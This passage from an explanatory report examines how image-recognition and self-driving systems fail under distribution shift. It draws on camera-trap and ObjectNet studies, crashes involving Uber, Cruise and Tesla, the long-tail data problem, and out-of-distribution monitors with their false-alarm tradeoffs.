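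*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with three photographs of cows and a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. For a third picture, with waves and a boat, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are only an illustration, but earlier experiments cited in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) provide stronger evidence. In those experiments, networks could name an object's category from popular datasets even after the experimenters had removed the object from the image.

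A shortcut even raises the score on held-out images, which contain the same coincidence.

Removing all context from the images would not be a good remedy. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, calls context a two-edged sword. A model that uses a nearby monitor to recognize a keyboard may fail on a keyboard by itself, but image networks owe much of their success to context, and people depend on it too. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars slows down before any child is visible.

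None of these experiments used crosswalks, and no known public test has established whether the model in any Tesla uses white stripes as a shortcut for recognizing pedestrians.

### Camera traps, 2018

Beery and colleagues also measured how well models recognise familiar animals against unfamiliar backgrounds. They used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras in the wild triggered by motion or heat. The background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer picks the moment or the angle, which removes two common sources of bias.

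Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covers 15 kinds of animals. The researchers trained their models on images from ten locations, then tested them on images from other days at the same ten and from nine locations not used for training. They alternated training days with test days because a single cut-off date made the test harder. The vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons, so the distribution shifted even though the cameras stayed in place.

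The classifier mislabelled 19% of whole images at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both, so label shift probably doesn't explain the increase. Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than twice the rate at the familiar ones. Something besides the background must have contributed, perhaps the lighting or the type of camera.

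Extra images of the same places helped little. Using all the training images per location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped images of animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. By a rough fit to the results, the model needed 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at familiar ones.

The ability to find an animal carried over to new locations much better than the ability to name it. The researchers scored their detectors by mean average precision, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The score fell only from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. When they used the most confident detection from each short burst of pictures, it was about 85% at both. In the Tempe crash, the software also detected an object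 but failed to name it, though possibly for different reasons.

These detection results would be less reassuring in a car. The traps took about one picture per second, so an animal could move into a clearer position between pictures, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. The averages also don't show that, to find 95% of the animals, a detector had to accept so many doubtful candidates that only 1% of its detections were correct. A car that braked for every such detection would stop too often to drive normally.

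Researchers still use this dataset. *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with pictures from the African savanna to test how a change of continent affects models' performance.

### ObjectNet, 2019

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph household objects at home. They deliberately varied the background, the camera angle and the object's orientation by having an app choose each at random, so a chair might have to lie on its side in a bathroom. The resulting test set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, the collection on which the researchers' six networks were trained.

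On the shared categories, the networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. They dated from 2012 to 2018, and the newer ones scored higher on both tests, but the gap remained. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for background, 20 for orientation and 15 for camera angle. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers kept only the favourable conditions. In a pilot, seven people named the objects in the pictures with about 95% accuracy.

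Borji argued that part of the drop came from making the networks label a whole room, often with several objects in it, whereas ImageNet pictures tend to show one object close up. He drew a box around the relevant object in each of 18,574 images and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. He estimated that cropping recovers 10 to 15 points of the published loss, and that even a gain of 30 points would leave a gap of at least 15. Odd angles and backgrounds therefore explain only part of ObjectNet's published drop. *Objaverse* (2022) later found that recognition was much worse from unusual orientations even in computer-generated images of single objects against a plain background.

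ObjectNet excludes people for privacy reasons. It gives reason to suspect that a model might fail on someone crouching or lying in the road, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Street scenes across datasets

Researchers usually study distribution shift in street scenes by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. The city, the camera and often the weather all change at once, so the results show how much performance drops more clearly than why it drops.

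Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same detector design separately on four public datasets and tested each version on all four. Two of the datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, consist of driving scenes, and BDD100K is more varied, with night, rain and snow. The detector trained on Cityscapes had a mean average precision of 0.402 out of 1 on Cityscapes but 0.025 on BDD100K, which is close to useless. The detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.298 on BDD100K and 0.275 on Cityscapes.

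The paper's text and table contradict each other about which of these detectors was trained on which dataset. The figures above follow the table, which matches the abstract and is more plausible, since a detector trained on rain and darkness should handle plain scenes better than one trained on plain scenes handles rain and darkness. The scores cover all object classes the datasets share, not just pedestrians, and the detector has an older design.

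Newer detectors can also perform much worse when their training data differs from the images they are tested on. In *BMD-45*, a recent design scored 0.838 when trained on the dataset's own traffic-camera images and 0.336 when trained on another collection. That collection had 1.21 million labelled boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, because each vehicle appeared in many frames.

*Descriptor* (2026) introduces a dataset of infrared and ordinary camera images from driving. It is more directly relevant to pedestrians because it measures how well detectors find people. Detectors trained on one much larger dataset did poorly on the others, so here too a larger training set did not guarantee good performance on other datasets. Infrared images generally gave better results than ordinary ones. Some caution is warranted because the new dataset bears the name of a manufacturer of infrared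 sensors, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

### Night, weather and general-purpose models

Darkness is an obvious shift, but researchers have tested surprisingly little how it affects models that predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) reports that one standard dataset for this task has no night-time clips and another has three out of 347. Specialised models have reached about 90% accuracy on those datasets, mostly in daylight. Takken and You also cite Elgazwy and colleagues (2025), who found that existing models were not robust enough to rain and fog and built one that first restores the blurred image.

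Takken and You collected dashcam footage from six cities and cut two-second clips that end when a pedestrian either starts to cross or does not. They gave 115 of these clips to five people and to two large vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that accept images or video as well as text. The last row of the table is a simple baseline calculated from the 32 clips in which the pedestrian crossed.

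| | Correct answers | Crossings predicted | "Will cross" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people (average) | 88% | 86% | 76% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 53% | 35% |
| Always answering "will not cross" | 72% | 0% | none given |

ChatGPT got eight more clips right than the baseline, and Gemini got fewer right. Overall accuracy makes a model that guesses cautiously look better than it is, so the second column matters more for safety. ChatGPT missed about a third of the people who stepped into the road, and Gemini missed nearly half.

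The people did not do better than the models in every case. In a clip from Buenos Aires, a pedestrian hurried out from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. Both models answered correctly, and all five people were wrong. In a New York clip, a lamppost briefly hid a poorly lit pedestrian who then crossed. All five people predicted the crossing, but Gemini did not. In a Madrid clip, everyone failed because the pedestrian was waiting for a traffic light that the clip did not show.

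The comparison does not establish that darkness caused the models' errors, because Takken and You tested no daytime clips. It also doesn't measure whether the models can detect pedestrians. Takken and You located the pedestrians with separate software and marked them with boxes, so the test left out anyone the software missed. One person assigned all the correct answers, and with only 115 clips, ChatGPT's lead over the baseline could be luck. Neither model is a driving system, and each received the clips from a city as one edited video.

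Takken and You also noticed that people in their Amsterdam footage were more likely to cross away from a crosswalk than people in Tokyo. If that holds generally, the correct forecast for the same image of someone at an unmarked kerb differs between the two cities, which is concept shift. Both models had their lowest combined scores in Amsterdam, though that result is based on 15 clips.

Neither Takken and You nor Chakraborty and colleagues report results for children or for people in unusual postures. But Takken and You cite earlier work in which models often failed to detect pedestrians who appeared small in the image. A child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance, so models may miss children more often.

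### Sudden collapse or gradual decline

Lohn disputes both that AI works well within certain bounds and that it breaks as soon as it leaves them, which is what people often mean when they call it brittle. He degraded 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches that covered part of the image, each at ten strengths. He ran five standard networks on the results without retraining them.

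In most of the curves, accuracy fell gradually, though some declines were more sudden. With one type of blur, accuracy declined in a nearly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Networks with similar scores on clean images could react quite differently to darkness. All five networks did worse with many small patches, which resemble snow, than with one large patch that covered the same area.

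Lohn also compared published results for a speech recognition system with those for people. On one set of newspaper sentences read aloud, the system got 3% of words wrong and people got 5% wrong. With real background noise, the system got 22% wrong and people got 12% wrong. Noise hurt the system more than the people, but the system still got most words right. Lohn acknowledges that its training data may have included similar noise, in which case this was not really a test outside the training conditions. He did not compare networks with people on his degraded pictures, but a study he cites found that people handled most such distortions better than networks did.

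These are old networks, and the curves are smooth partly because they are averages. Each curve combines results for 1,000 pictures, and the network is either right or wrong about each one. Software likewise either detects or misses a pedestrian in the middle of a block. With the odds of 1 to 200 from the example above, evidence of 400 to 1 in good light gives a probability of 67%. As dusk weakens the evidence to 200 to 1 and then 100 to 1, the probability falls to 50% and then 33%. The decline is gradual, but software with a threshold of 50% keeps the detection at one moment and discards it at the next. The light level at which this happens would differ slightly from one pedestrian to another, so the average across many pedestrians would again be a smooth curve.

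The losses after a change of place vary more. The error rate in the 2018 camera-trap study roughly doubled, which is serious but not a collapse. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reported that accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically", when the background changed and species appeared that the model had never learned. The fall from 0.298 to 0.025 between the two driving datasets was also catastrophic. There is good evidence that accuracy declines gradually when a single property of the image worsens by degrees, as light does at dusk. That pattern is a poor guide to a move between cities, where many things change at once and there may be no intermediate stage in which anyone could notice the decline. Detector scores also don't show what a car would do, which is why simulation benchmarks such as Fail2Drive test whole driving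 systems.

Lohn's other objection is that image classifiers make too many errors even inside the bounds. The best classifiers of 2020 still made more than one error in 100 on pictures that matched their training data. If a system processed ten images per second and every error counted as a failure, it would need 99.999997% accuracy to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding of the aviation targets he lists. Real systems can tolerate more errors per image because they combine many frames and sometimes several sensors. Combining them helps less with distribution shift, because darkness or an unfamiliar street affects every frame and every camera at once.

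## Whether missing training data was the cause, and whether more data is the cure

The usual explanation of the example is that the training data included few pedestrians away from crosswalks, so the model did not learn to recognise them and the car did not brake. Each step is plausible, but explaining a particular crash requires evidence for every step, and a fix aimed at the wrong one would leave the car about as dangerous as before.

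### The explanation applied to Tempe

Uber never published its training data, so the claim that it included few pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk is a guess. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing on the test route, so its recordings probably contained many of them. It is unknown whether anyone labelled those recordings and trained the model on them.

The claim about recognition fits better, since the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. But she was also pushing a bicycle in the dark, and too few training images of people walking with bicycles would explain the labels in the log at least as well as too few images of people away from crosswalks.

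The argument is weakest in its step from recognition to braking. A car can brake for an object without identifying it as a person, as long as it predicts that the object will be in the way. Uber's engineers designed the software to discard an object's history when its label changed and to delay emergency braking, and more training images would not have changed either rule.

A data gap exists when the designers want a behaviour but the training examples fail to teach it. A specification gap exists when the designers never decided that the system should behave that way, or decided on something else. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether adding examples, without changing the rest of the design, would have prevented the crash. In Tempe it might have, because a steady "pedestrian" label from early on could have let the software predict that Herzberg would keep crossing. A data gap may therefore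 have contributed, but the wrong label led to a wrong forecast only because of how Uber had designed the system.

The distinction is harder to draw for an end-to-end system such as Tesla's, where examples largely replace written rules. More examples help only if they show the behaviour the designers want. Human drivers often speed and fail to yield at crosswalks, and a model that imitates them could learn both habits however many recordings it trains on. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition supports the allegation with three links to videos. If the allegation is true, a shortage of recordings is only one possible cause, because the recorded drivers may have been speeding too.

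### Three meanings of "edge case"

Companies often call a failure of this sort an edge case. The term can mean that a situation is rare, that it is new to the system, or that it combines ordinary things in an unusual way. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He complains that companies use the term to play down embarrassing incidents.

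His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Such clothing is common, but the developers had apparently not trained the system in rain or around construction zones, where people wear it.

To illustrate combinations, he describes two scenes with a stop sign, a pole and a person. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds a movable pole with the same sign, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

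These meanings suggest different remedies. Driving more miles eventually turns up rare things, and a developer who knows what is missing can collect it. Combinations are harder to cover because their number multiplies with each added property. Ten properties of a scene with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations.

Koopman also argues that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle is an edge case by definition, because the vehicle was under-trained for it. That is too broad, since Uber's one-second delay was neither an equipment defect nor a lack of training.

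People crossing away from a crosswalk are not rare, as the city's count on Mill Avenue showed. Koopman's list of local knowledge includes students who run from their buses across a busy road a few minutes before university classes start. Such crossings can still be edge cases if the training data lacks them or if the designers did not provide for them, as in Tempe. Herzberg's crossing was arguably also an unusual combination of a pedestrian, a bicycle and a dark road.

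### Railway crossings

Railway crossings are also common, and they stay in the same place and have signs, lights and often gates. Yet Tesla drivers have repeatedly reported that FSD mishandles them. In September 2025 six drivers told NBC News about these problems and four of them supplied videos, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). NBC found seven more videos online, the earliest from June 2023, and NHTSA told NBC that it had raised the issue with Tesla. One of the six drivers, Italo Frigoli of Texas, had to brake hard to avoid a collision. The failure recurred when NBC rode with him on a later drive, according to Newser's *Drivers Report Problems With Teslas, Railroad Crossings* (2025). NBC also counted more than 40 reports on social media, according to a March article by Electrek (2026).

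A letter from two US senators to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), describes an Ohio incident in which a Tesla drove through a crossing arm and skidded off the road near an oncoming train. The signals had been flashing for several seconds. In Texas in April 2026, a Tesla on FSD crossed the tracks with the barriers down, and the train passed less than two seconds later, according to Electrek (2026).

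NHTSA has not made a finding about these crossings. In October 2025, it opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the 58 incidents involved red lights or wrong lanes, and NHTSA named railway crossings as one place where similar behaviour might arise. In a letter to Tesla that December, it added violations at railway crossings to its definition of the alleged defect (NHTSA, 2025).

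Experts have suggested that Tesla trained the software on too little data about railroad crossings, according to Carscoops. That is a guess, but it could be true even though crossings are common. Most drivers reach the tracks when no train is coming, so most recordings would show a car driving across, and only a small share would show flashing lights and a lowered gate.

Other explanations are possible too. In one video that Carscoops describes, the car seemed to follow a green traffic light beyond the crossing, which would make the problem an unusual combination of ordinary signals. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes an August 2026 incident based on the driver's account and dashcam video. The car, running FSD version 14.3.7, approached an active crossing at 14 km/h, slowed, and then tried to cross as the train came, until the driver braked. Since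 the car slowed, it may have detected the signals or the train and still planned to go. Video from outside the model can't show which explanation is right.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. She had walked into a marked crosswalk against the signal, passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 35 km/h, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

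Cruise's leaders called this an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case" when they justified keeping the fleet on the road. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that a vehicle knocking a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. The timeline below comes from his companion paper, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He assembled it from a partly redacted investigation that Cruise commissioned. Times count from the robotaxi's impact with the woman. The last column is an interpretation of his account.

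| Time | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 s before | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from about 9 to 22 km/h | A rule to slow for anyone in a crosswalk |
| 4.8 s before | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one | A design that can represent crashes between other road users |
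| 2.0 s before | The software loses steady track of her | Better tracking, possibly with more training examples |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead, and the brake command follows about half a second later | A quicker response, at the risk of more false alarms |
| 1.8 s after | The software has mistaken the impact for one from the side, and the robotaxi moves off to pull over | A rule to wait for remote staff after hitting someone |
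| While it drags her | A side camera shows her legs, but the software does not recognise them | Training examples of a person trapped under the car |

Only the failure to recognise the pedestrian's legs was clearly due to missing training data. Koopman infers that the data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under the vehicle, which is very likely, since hardly anyone would have taken one. Training on such pictures might have prevented the dragging but not the initial impact. The investigators calculated that the robotaxi would have had just enough room to stop before hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

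The robotaxi correctly predicted that she would clear its lane in time, but it should not have accelerated on that basis, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It did better than Uber's car in Tempe in treating an unidentified object in its path as a possible person and braking hard, though it braked too late.

### The case for a large fleet

Tesla's main advantage over companies with test fleets of a few hundred cars is that it can collect examples much faster. If each of its 1.7 million FSD customers drove 20 miles a day with the software on, they would cover 34 million miles daily, and a situation that arises once in 10 million miles would occur about three times a day.

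The argument for more data depends on which examples Tesla collects as well as how many. At a Tesla event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, described how the software reported a bicycle mounted on the back of a car as a car and a separate bicycle. Tesla could collect similar pictures from its fleet, have people label them correctly and retrain the model. Customers also help find errors, because when a driver takes over, the software was often about to make a mistake. Once Tesla has corrected a fault, it can send the new software to every compatible car, whereas human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes.

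There is some evidence that Tesla does fix specific faults. NHTSA found that several cars on FSD had run red lights at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and it understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. NHTSA does not say whether Tesla retrained the model or changed something only for that junction, and only retraining would be likely to help elsewhere. Lambert reports that Tesla also claimed in its release notes for version 14.3 that the software had become better at handling "rare and unusual objects" that stick out or hang into the car's path. He argues that this should cover a lowered gate or a moving train, which seems a stretch because the note is about obstacles, not signals.

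The railway reports are harder to reconcile with the fleet argument. They run from June 2023 to August 2026, a period in which Tesla replaced its modular software with an end-to-end system and released many versions of it. Its cars must have driven over many crossings in that time, so a lack of miles can't be the reason for the failures. Tesla may have collected too few recordings of approaching trains, trained on them without success, or given priority to other faults. The failure may also have become much rarer per crossing while growing use of FSD keeps producing new videos. Deciding between these explanations would require a count of all the crossings driven, including the uneventful ones.

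Electrek quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as conceding in 2026 that it takes "several years" to go from software that "sort of works" to software much safer than a human.

### The long tail

Koopman doubts that any fleet can collect enough data to solve the problem. He compares it to estimating Powerball's payouts from a sample of a million tickets. The sample would probably contain no prize of a million dollars or more, though those prizes exist and matter most. Any given rare situation on the road is probably missing from the training data, but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Statisticians call this a heavy or long tail.

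How much data can help depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose situations of kind *i* occur at an average rate of *pᵢ* per mile, independently of one another, and the fleet has recorded *n* miles. The chance that the recordings contain no example of that kind is about e^(−n·pᵢ). The rate at which a car meets kinds that the recordings lack is then:

U(n) = Σ pᵢ · e^(−n·pᵢ)

The next table applies this to two invented worlds. The first has 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once in 10 million miles, and the second has a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. A car in either world meets a rare situation about once in 10,000 miles, so the worlds look the same at first.

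| Miles recorded | Miles between unrecorded kinds, 1,000 kinds | Miles between unrecorded kinds, a million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 220 million | 10,100 |
| 1 billion | Practically never | 11,100 |
| 10 billion | Practically never | 27,200 |

If there are 1,000 kinds, the fleet argument is right, and a company could record nearly all of them within weeks. If there are a million, 10 billion miles of recordings still leave the rate of surprises above a third of its starting level. Real roads surely mix both patterns, so progress can be fast at first and then slow as the frequent kinds run out.

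A company with the recordings could estimate how often its cars will meet a kind of situation they haven't recorded. A standard result from I. J. Good and Alan Turing is that the chance of the next observation being of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. With a million kinds and a billion recorded miles, about 90,000 kinds would have appeared exactly once, which gives one new kind in about 11,000 miles, as in the table. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate kind, since a person crossing with a bicycle and a person crossing with a pram could be one kind or two.

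Koopman adds that collecting the right examples may not be enough. He cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end models because engineers have to discover which examples would change it, but he calls this speculation. Although the case concerns Waymo rather than Tesla, it is relevant to the fleet argument because school buses are common and the engineers knew exactly what was wrong.

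### Replies to the long tail

The calculation assumes that a model can handle only the kinds of situation in its recordings. Supporters of large end-to-end models, including Nebot and Berrio Perez, expect that a model that has learned how people move in general will cope with a pram after seeing enough bicycles. If so, the model might need examples of only a few thousand kinds of situation to handle a million.

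The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The detector that did poorly in *BMD-45* was trained on a large dataset showing relatively few different vehicles. This suggests that variety matters more than volume, and Tesla's fleet provides plenty of it. But ChatGPT, which was trained on far more varied material than any driving dataset, still missed many of the people who crossed in Takken and You's night-time clips. Some failures have nothing to do with generalisation. NHTSA reports that in the crashes reviewed for its visibility investigation, FSD did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired its cameras' view until immediately before the crash, if at all. More training might help the software notice glare, but it can't recover details the camera didn't record.

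Developers can also generate situations their cars haven't met. Simulation suits unusual combinations particularly well, because a program can put a pedestrian, a bicycle and a dark road together as often as engineers like. Koopman expects AI-generated examples to help with some combinations but not to be enough, because the generator is also a statistical model with limits. Developers also have to think of a situation before they can generate it. Cruise staff called their own crash scenario an "insane hypothetical", so they are unlikely to have simulated it beforehand.

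Perhaps the best reply is that no driver has seen everything. People fail too, as the driver of the Nissan did, and a car that still encounters unfamiliar situations could be safer than a human driver. Koopman accepts this standard in principle. He asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and he thinks that is easily a decade away for robotaxis, if it is possible at all. He also thinks people have a skill that the machines lack. He once saw a dog in the road and a person at the roadside, and slowed down only because something looked odd. The dog was straining on its hind legs against a cable leash he could not see, and he would have caught the leash if he had driven between them.

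Tesla publishes safety figures for FSD, but the Office of Senator Markey objects in a 2026 letter that they give a distorted picture. Such figures also measure the software together with the person supervising it. In the August incident, the software was about to drive in front of a train, but the driver braked, so there was no crash to count. An overall crash rate can also hide a weakness with pedestrians in the middle of a block.

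## How a system can notice unfamiliar conditions and what it does then

If no training set can contain everything, it would help to have software that detects unfamiliar conditions and makes the car more cautious. Engineers call this software a monitor. It runs alongside the perception system and scores each camera frame, or each object in it, for how unfamiliar or unreliable it looks. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

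### Signs of an unfamiliar input

Low confidence is the sign of unfamiliar conditions that takes the least computing to check. A classifier calculates a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With hardly any extra computing, a monitor can flag any object whose highest probability is below, say, 70%. This works only for objects that the perception system has reported. If the software missed a pedestrian altogether, the monitor has no low probability to flag unless it also looks at the candidates the software discarded.

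Another sign is distance from the training examples. Before a network classifies an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. The developers record the average features of the training images, μ, and how much the features vary, Σ. The monitor then calculates how far the features of a new image, *f*, lie from that average. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *d*:

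d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

If the features vary independently, this is the sum of their squared distances from their averages, with each distance measured in standard deviations before squaring. A feature that is 5 units from its average adds 25 to the sum if its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if its standard deviation is 10. However, the network learned these features for its own task, and if it learned to ignore whatever makes an image strange, that image's features will look ordinary.

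A monitor can also compare several models. Developers train, say, five networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on images like those in the training data, because they were all fitted to it, and can differ more on other images. Suppose they give a shape probabilities of 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5% of being a pedestrian. The average is 50%, the same as if all five had answered 50%. But widely scattered answers suggest that the training data did not determine the answer, while five answers of 50% suggest a blurred or ambiguous picture. Running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one, and computing power is scarce in a car. Because the networks learned from the same data, all five may also rely on the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

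The monitor can also compare sensors. If radar reports an object 60 metres ahead and the camera-based model reports an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the monitor can flag the conflict without prior examples of the fault. Overlapping cameras allow a weaker version of this check. It would reveal mud on one lens, but probably not fog, which affects every camera.

A pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk in clear daylight may not trigger most of these checks. The image is sharp and both the person and the street are ordinary, so only the combination is uncommon in the training data. Comparing sensors is the check most likely to help, since lidar could detect an object that the camera-based model had discarded.

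### How a network can be confidently wrong

The confidence check is not enough on its own, because nothing in a network's design ensures that it will give low confidence for unfamiliar images. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a network whose only categories are pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle must divide all its confidence among those three, even when the image shows a horse. A high probability for "cyclist" means only that the image fits "cyclist" better than the other two categories, even if it fits none of them well.

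With two categories, the probability depends only on the difference between their raw scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

A difference of 2 between the scores gives a probability of 88%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. Most image networks consist largely of linear steps joined at thresholds. If an input moves steadily away from the training data in one direction, the difference eventually grows in proportion to the distance, so the network usually assigns a higher probability to its answer as the input becomes stranger. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a real image can go, but distance from the training data does not by itself lower that probability.

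Training adds to the network's overconfidence. The usual error formula is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Raising *p* from 88% to 99.8% reduces the error from 0.13 to about 0.002, so training continues to push the scores apart long after the answer is right. Developers can correct for this by dividing all scores by a constant, chosen so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time on held-out images. Because the constant is fitted to the conditions in those images, the network can be overconfident again in fog or in another city.

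### The false-alarm problem

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare. In this invented example, 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of 10 million frames:

- 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 950 of them;
- 9,999,000 are ordinary, and the monitor flags 499,950 of them.

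Only 950 of the 500,900 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 530. If the monitor checked ten frames per second and reported every alarm, the driver would get about 1,800 an hour, of which three or four would be correct. Many alarms would merge into longer ones because neighbouring frames are so similar, but the proportion of correct alarms would still be low.

A designer can raise the threshold so that the monitor flags only the strangest frames, but the monitor then misses more of the unfamiliar ones. The table shows this tradeoff, assuming that the monitor's scores for ordinary and unfamiliar frames follow two bell curves of equal width.

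| Ordinary frames wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar frames caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 83% | 1 in 121 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 1 in 18 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 1 in 4 |

To make even a quarter of the alarms right, the designer has to let two thirds of the unfamiliar frames pass without one.

Designers are under pressure to move down this table. Drivers notice false alarms every day, complain about them and learn to ignore them, while a missed alarm usually has no consequence because most unfamiliar frames do not lead to a crash. Designers can also keep the threshold but make the alarm quieter, or delay it until the signal has lasted a second or two. The delay removes brief false alarms but uses up time the car may need, as happened when Uber suppressed emergency braking for a second.

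The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common the condition is. On a road heading into a low sun, 1 frame in 20 might contain glare strong enough to matter, and half of the same monitor's alarms would then be right. A car can calculate where the sun is from the time, its location and its heading, so designers could make the monitor more sensitive on such a road without adding false alarms at noon.

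### The crash near Rimrock, Arizona

Tesla's degradation detection is a narrower monitor. It is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' images are poor, whether or not the scene is unusual. Tesla developed it in 2021, when the company began to leave radar out of its cars.

The crash that drew attention to it happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, about 160 km north of Phoenix. Connecticut Public (2024) reports the Arizona Department of Public Safety's account. Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman named Johna Story, who died at the scene. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

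The Arizona police put the crash just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, while NHTSA dates it 28 November. NHTSA may have used Coordinated Universal Time, in which the crash happened just after midnight on the 28th, though neither agency has said so.

Tesla's driver assistance was on. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* calls Story's death the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation. That can only be true of FSD, because cars running Autopilot had killed pedestrians before, including the man in Kanagawa in 2018. The article attributes the earlier collision on the road to sun glare as well, so glare was evidently a problem for human drivers there too.

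Story's daughter sued Tesla, and the company settled by the start of July 2026. Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* reports that Tesla did not disclose the terms. The settlement therefore does not establish whether the car detected Story or warned the driver.

### What NHTSA found

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars. At that stage, the agency described the possible defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility.

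On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often precedes a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It describes the possible defect more specifically than before, saying that the degradation detection system may fail to detect that the cameras' performance has deteriorated and to warn the driver.

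In the crashes the agency reviewed, the warning came immediately before the crash or not at all. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor thus failed along with the perception system, when it was needed most.

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA does not state this. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. A warning half a second earlier would count as an effect, so this does not mean the update would have prevented those three crashes. By Tesla's estimate, it would not have affected the other six. NHTSA is concerned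 about both the original and updated versions. In March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

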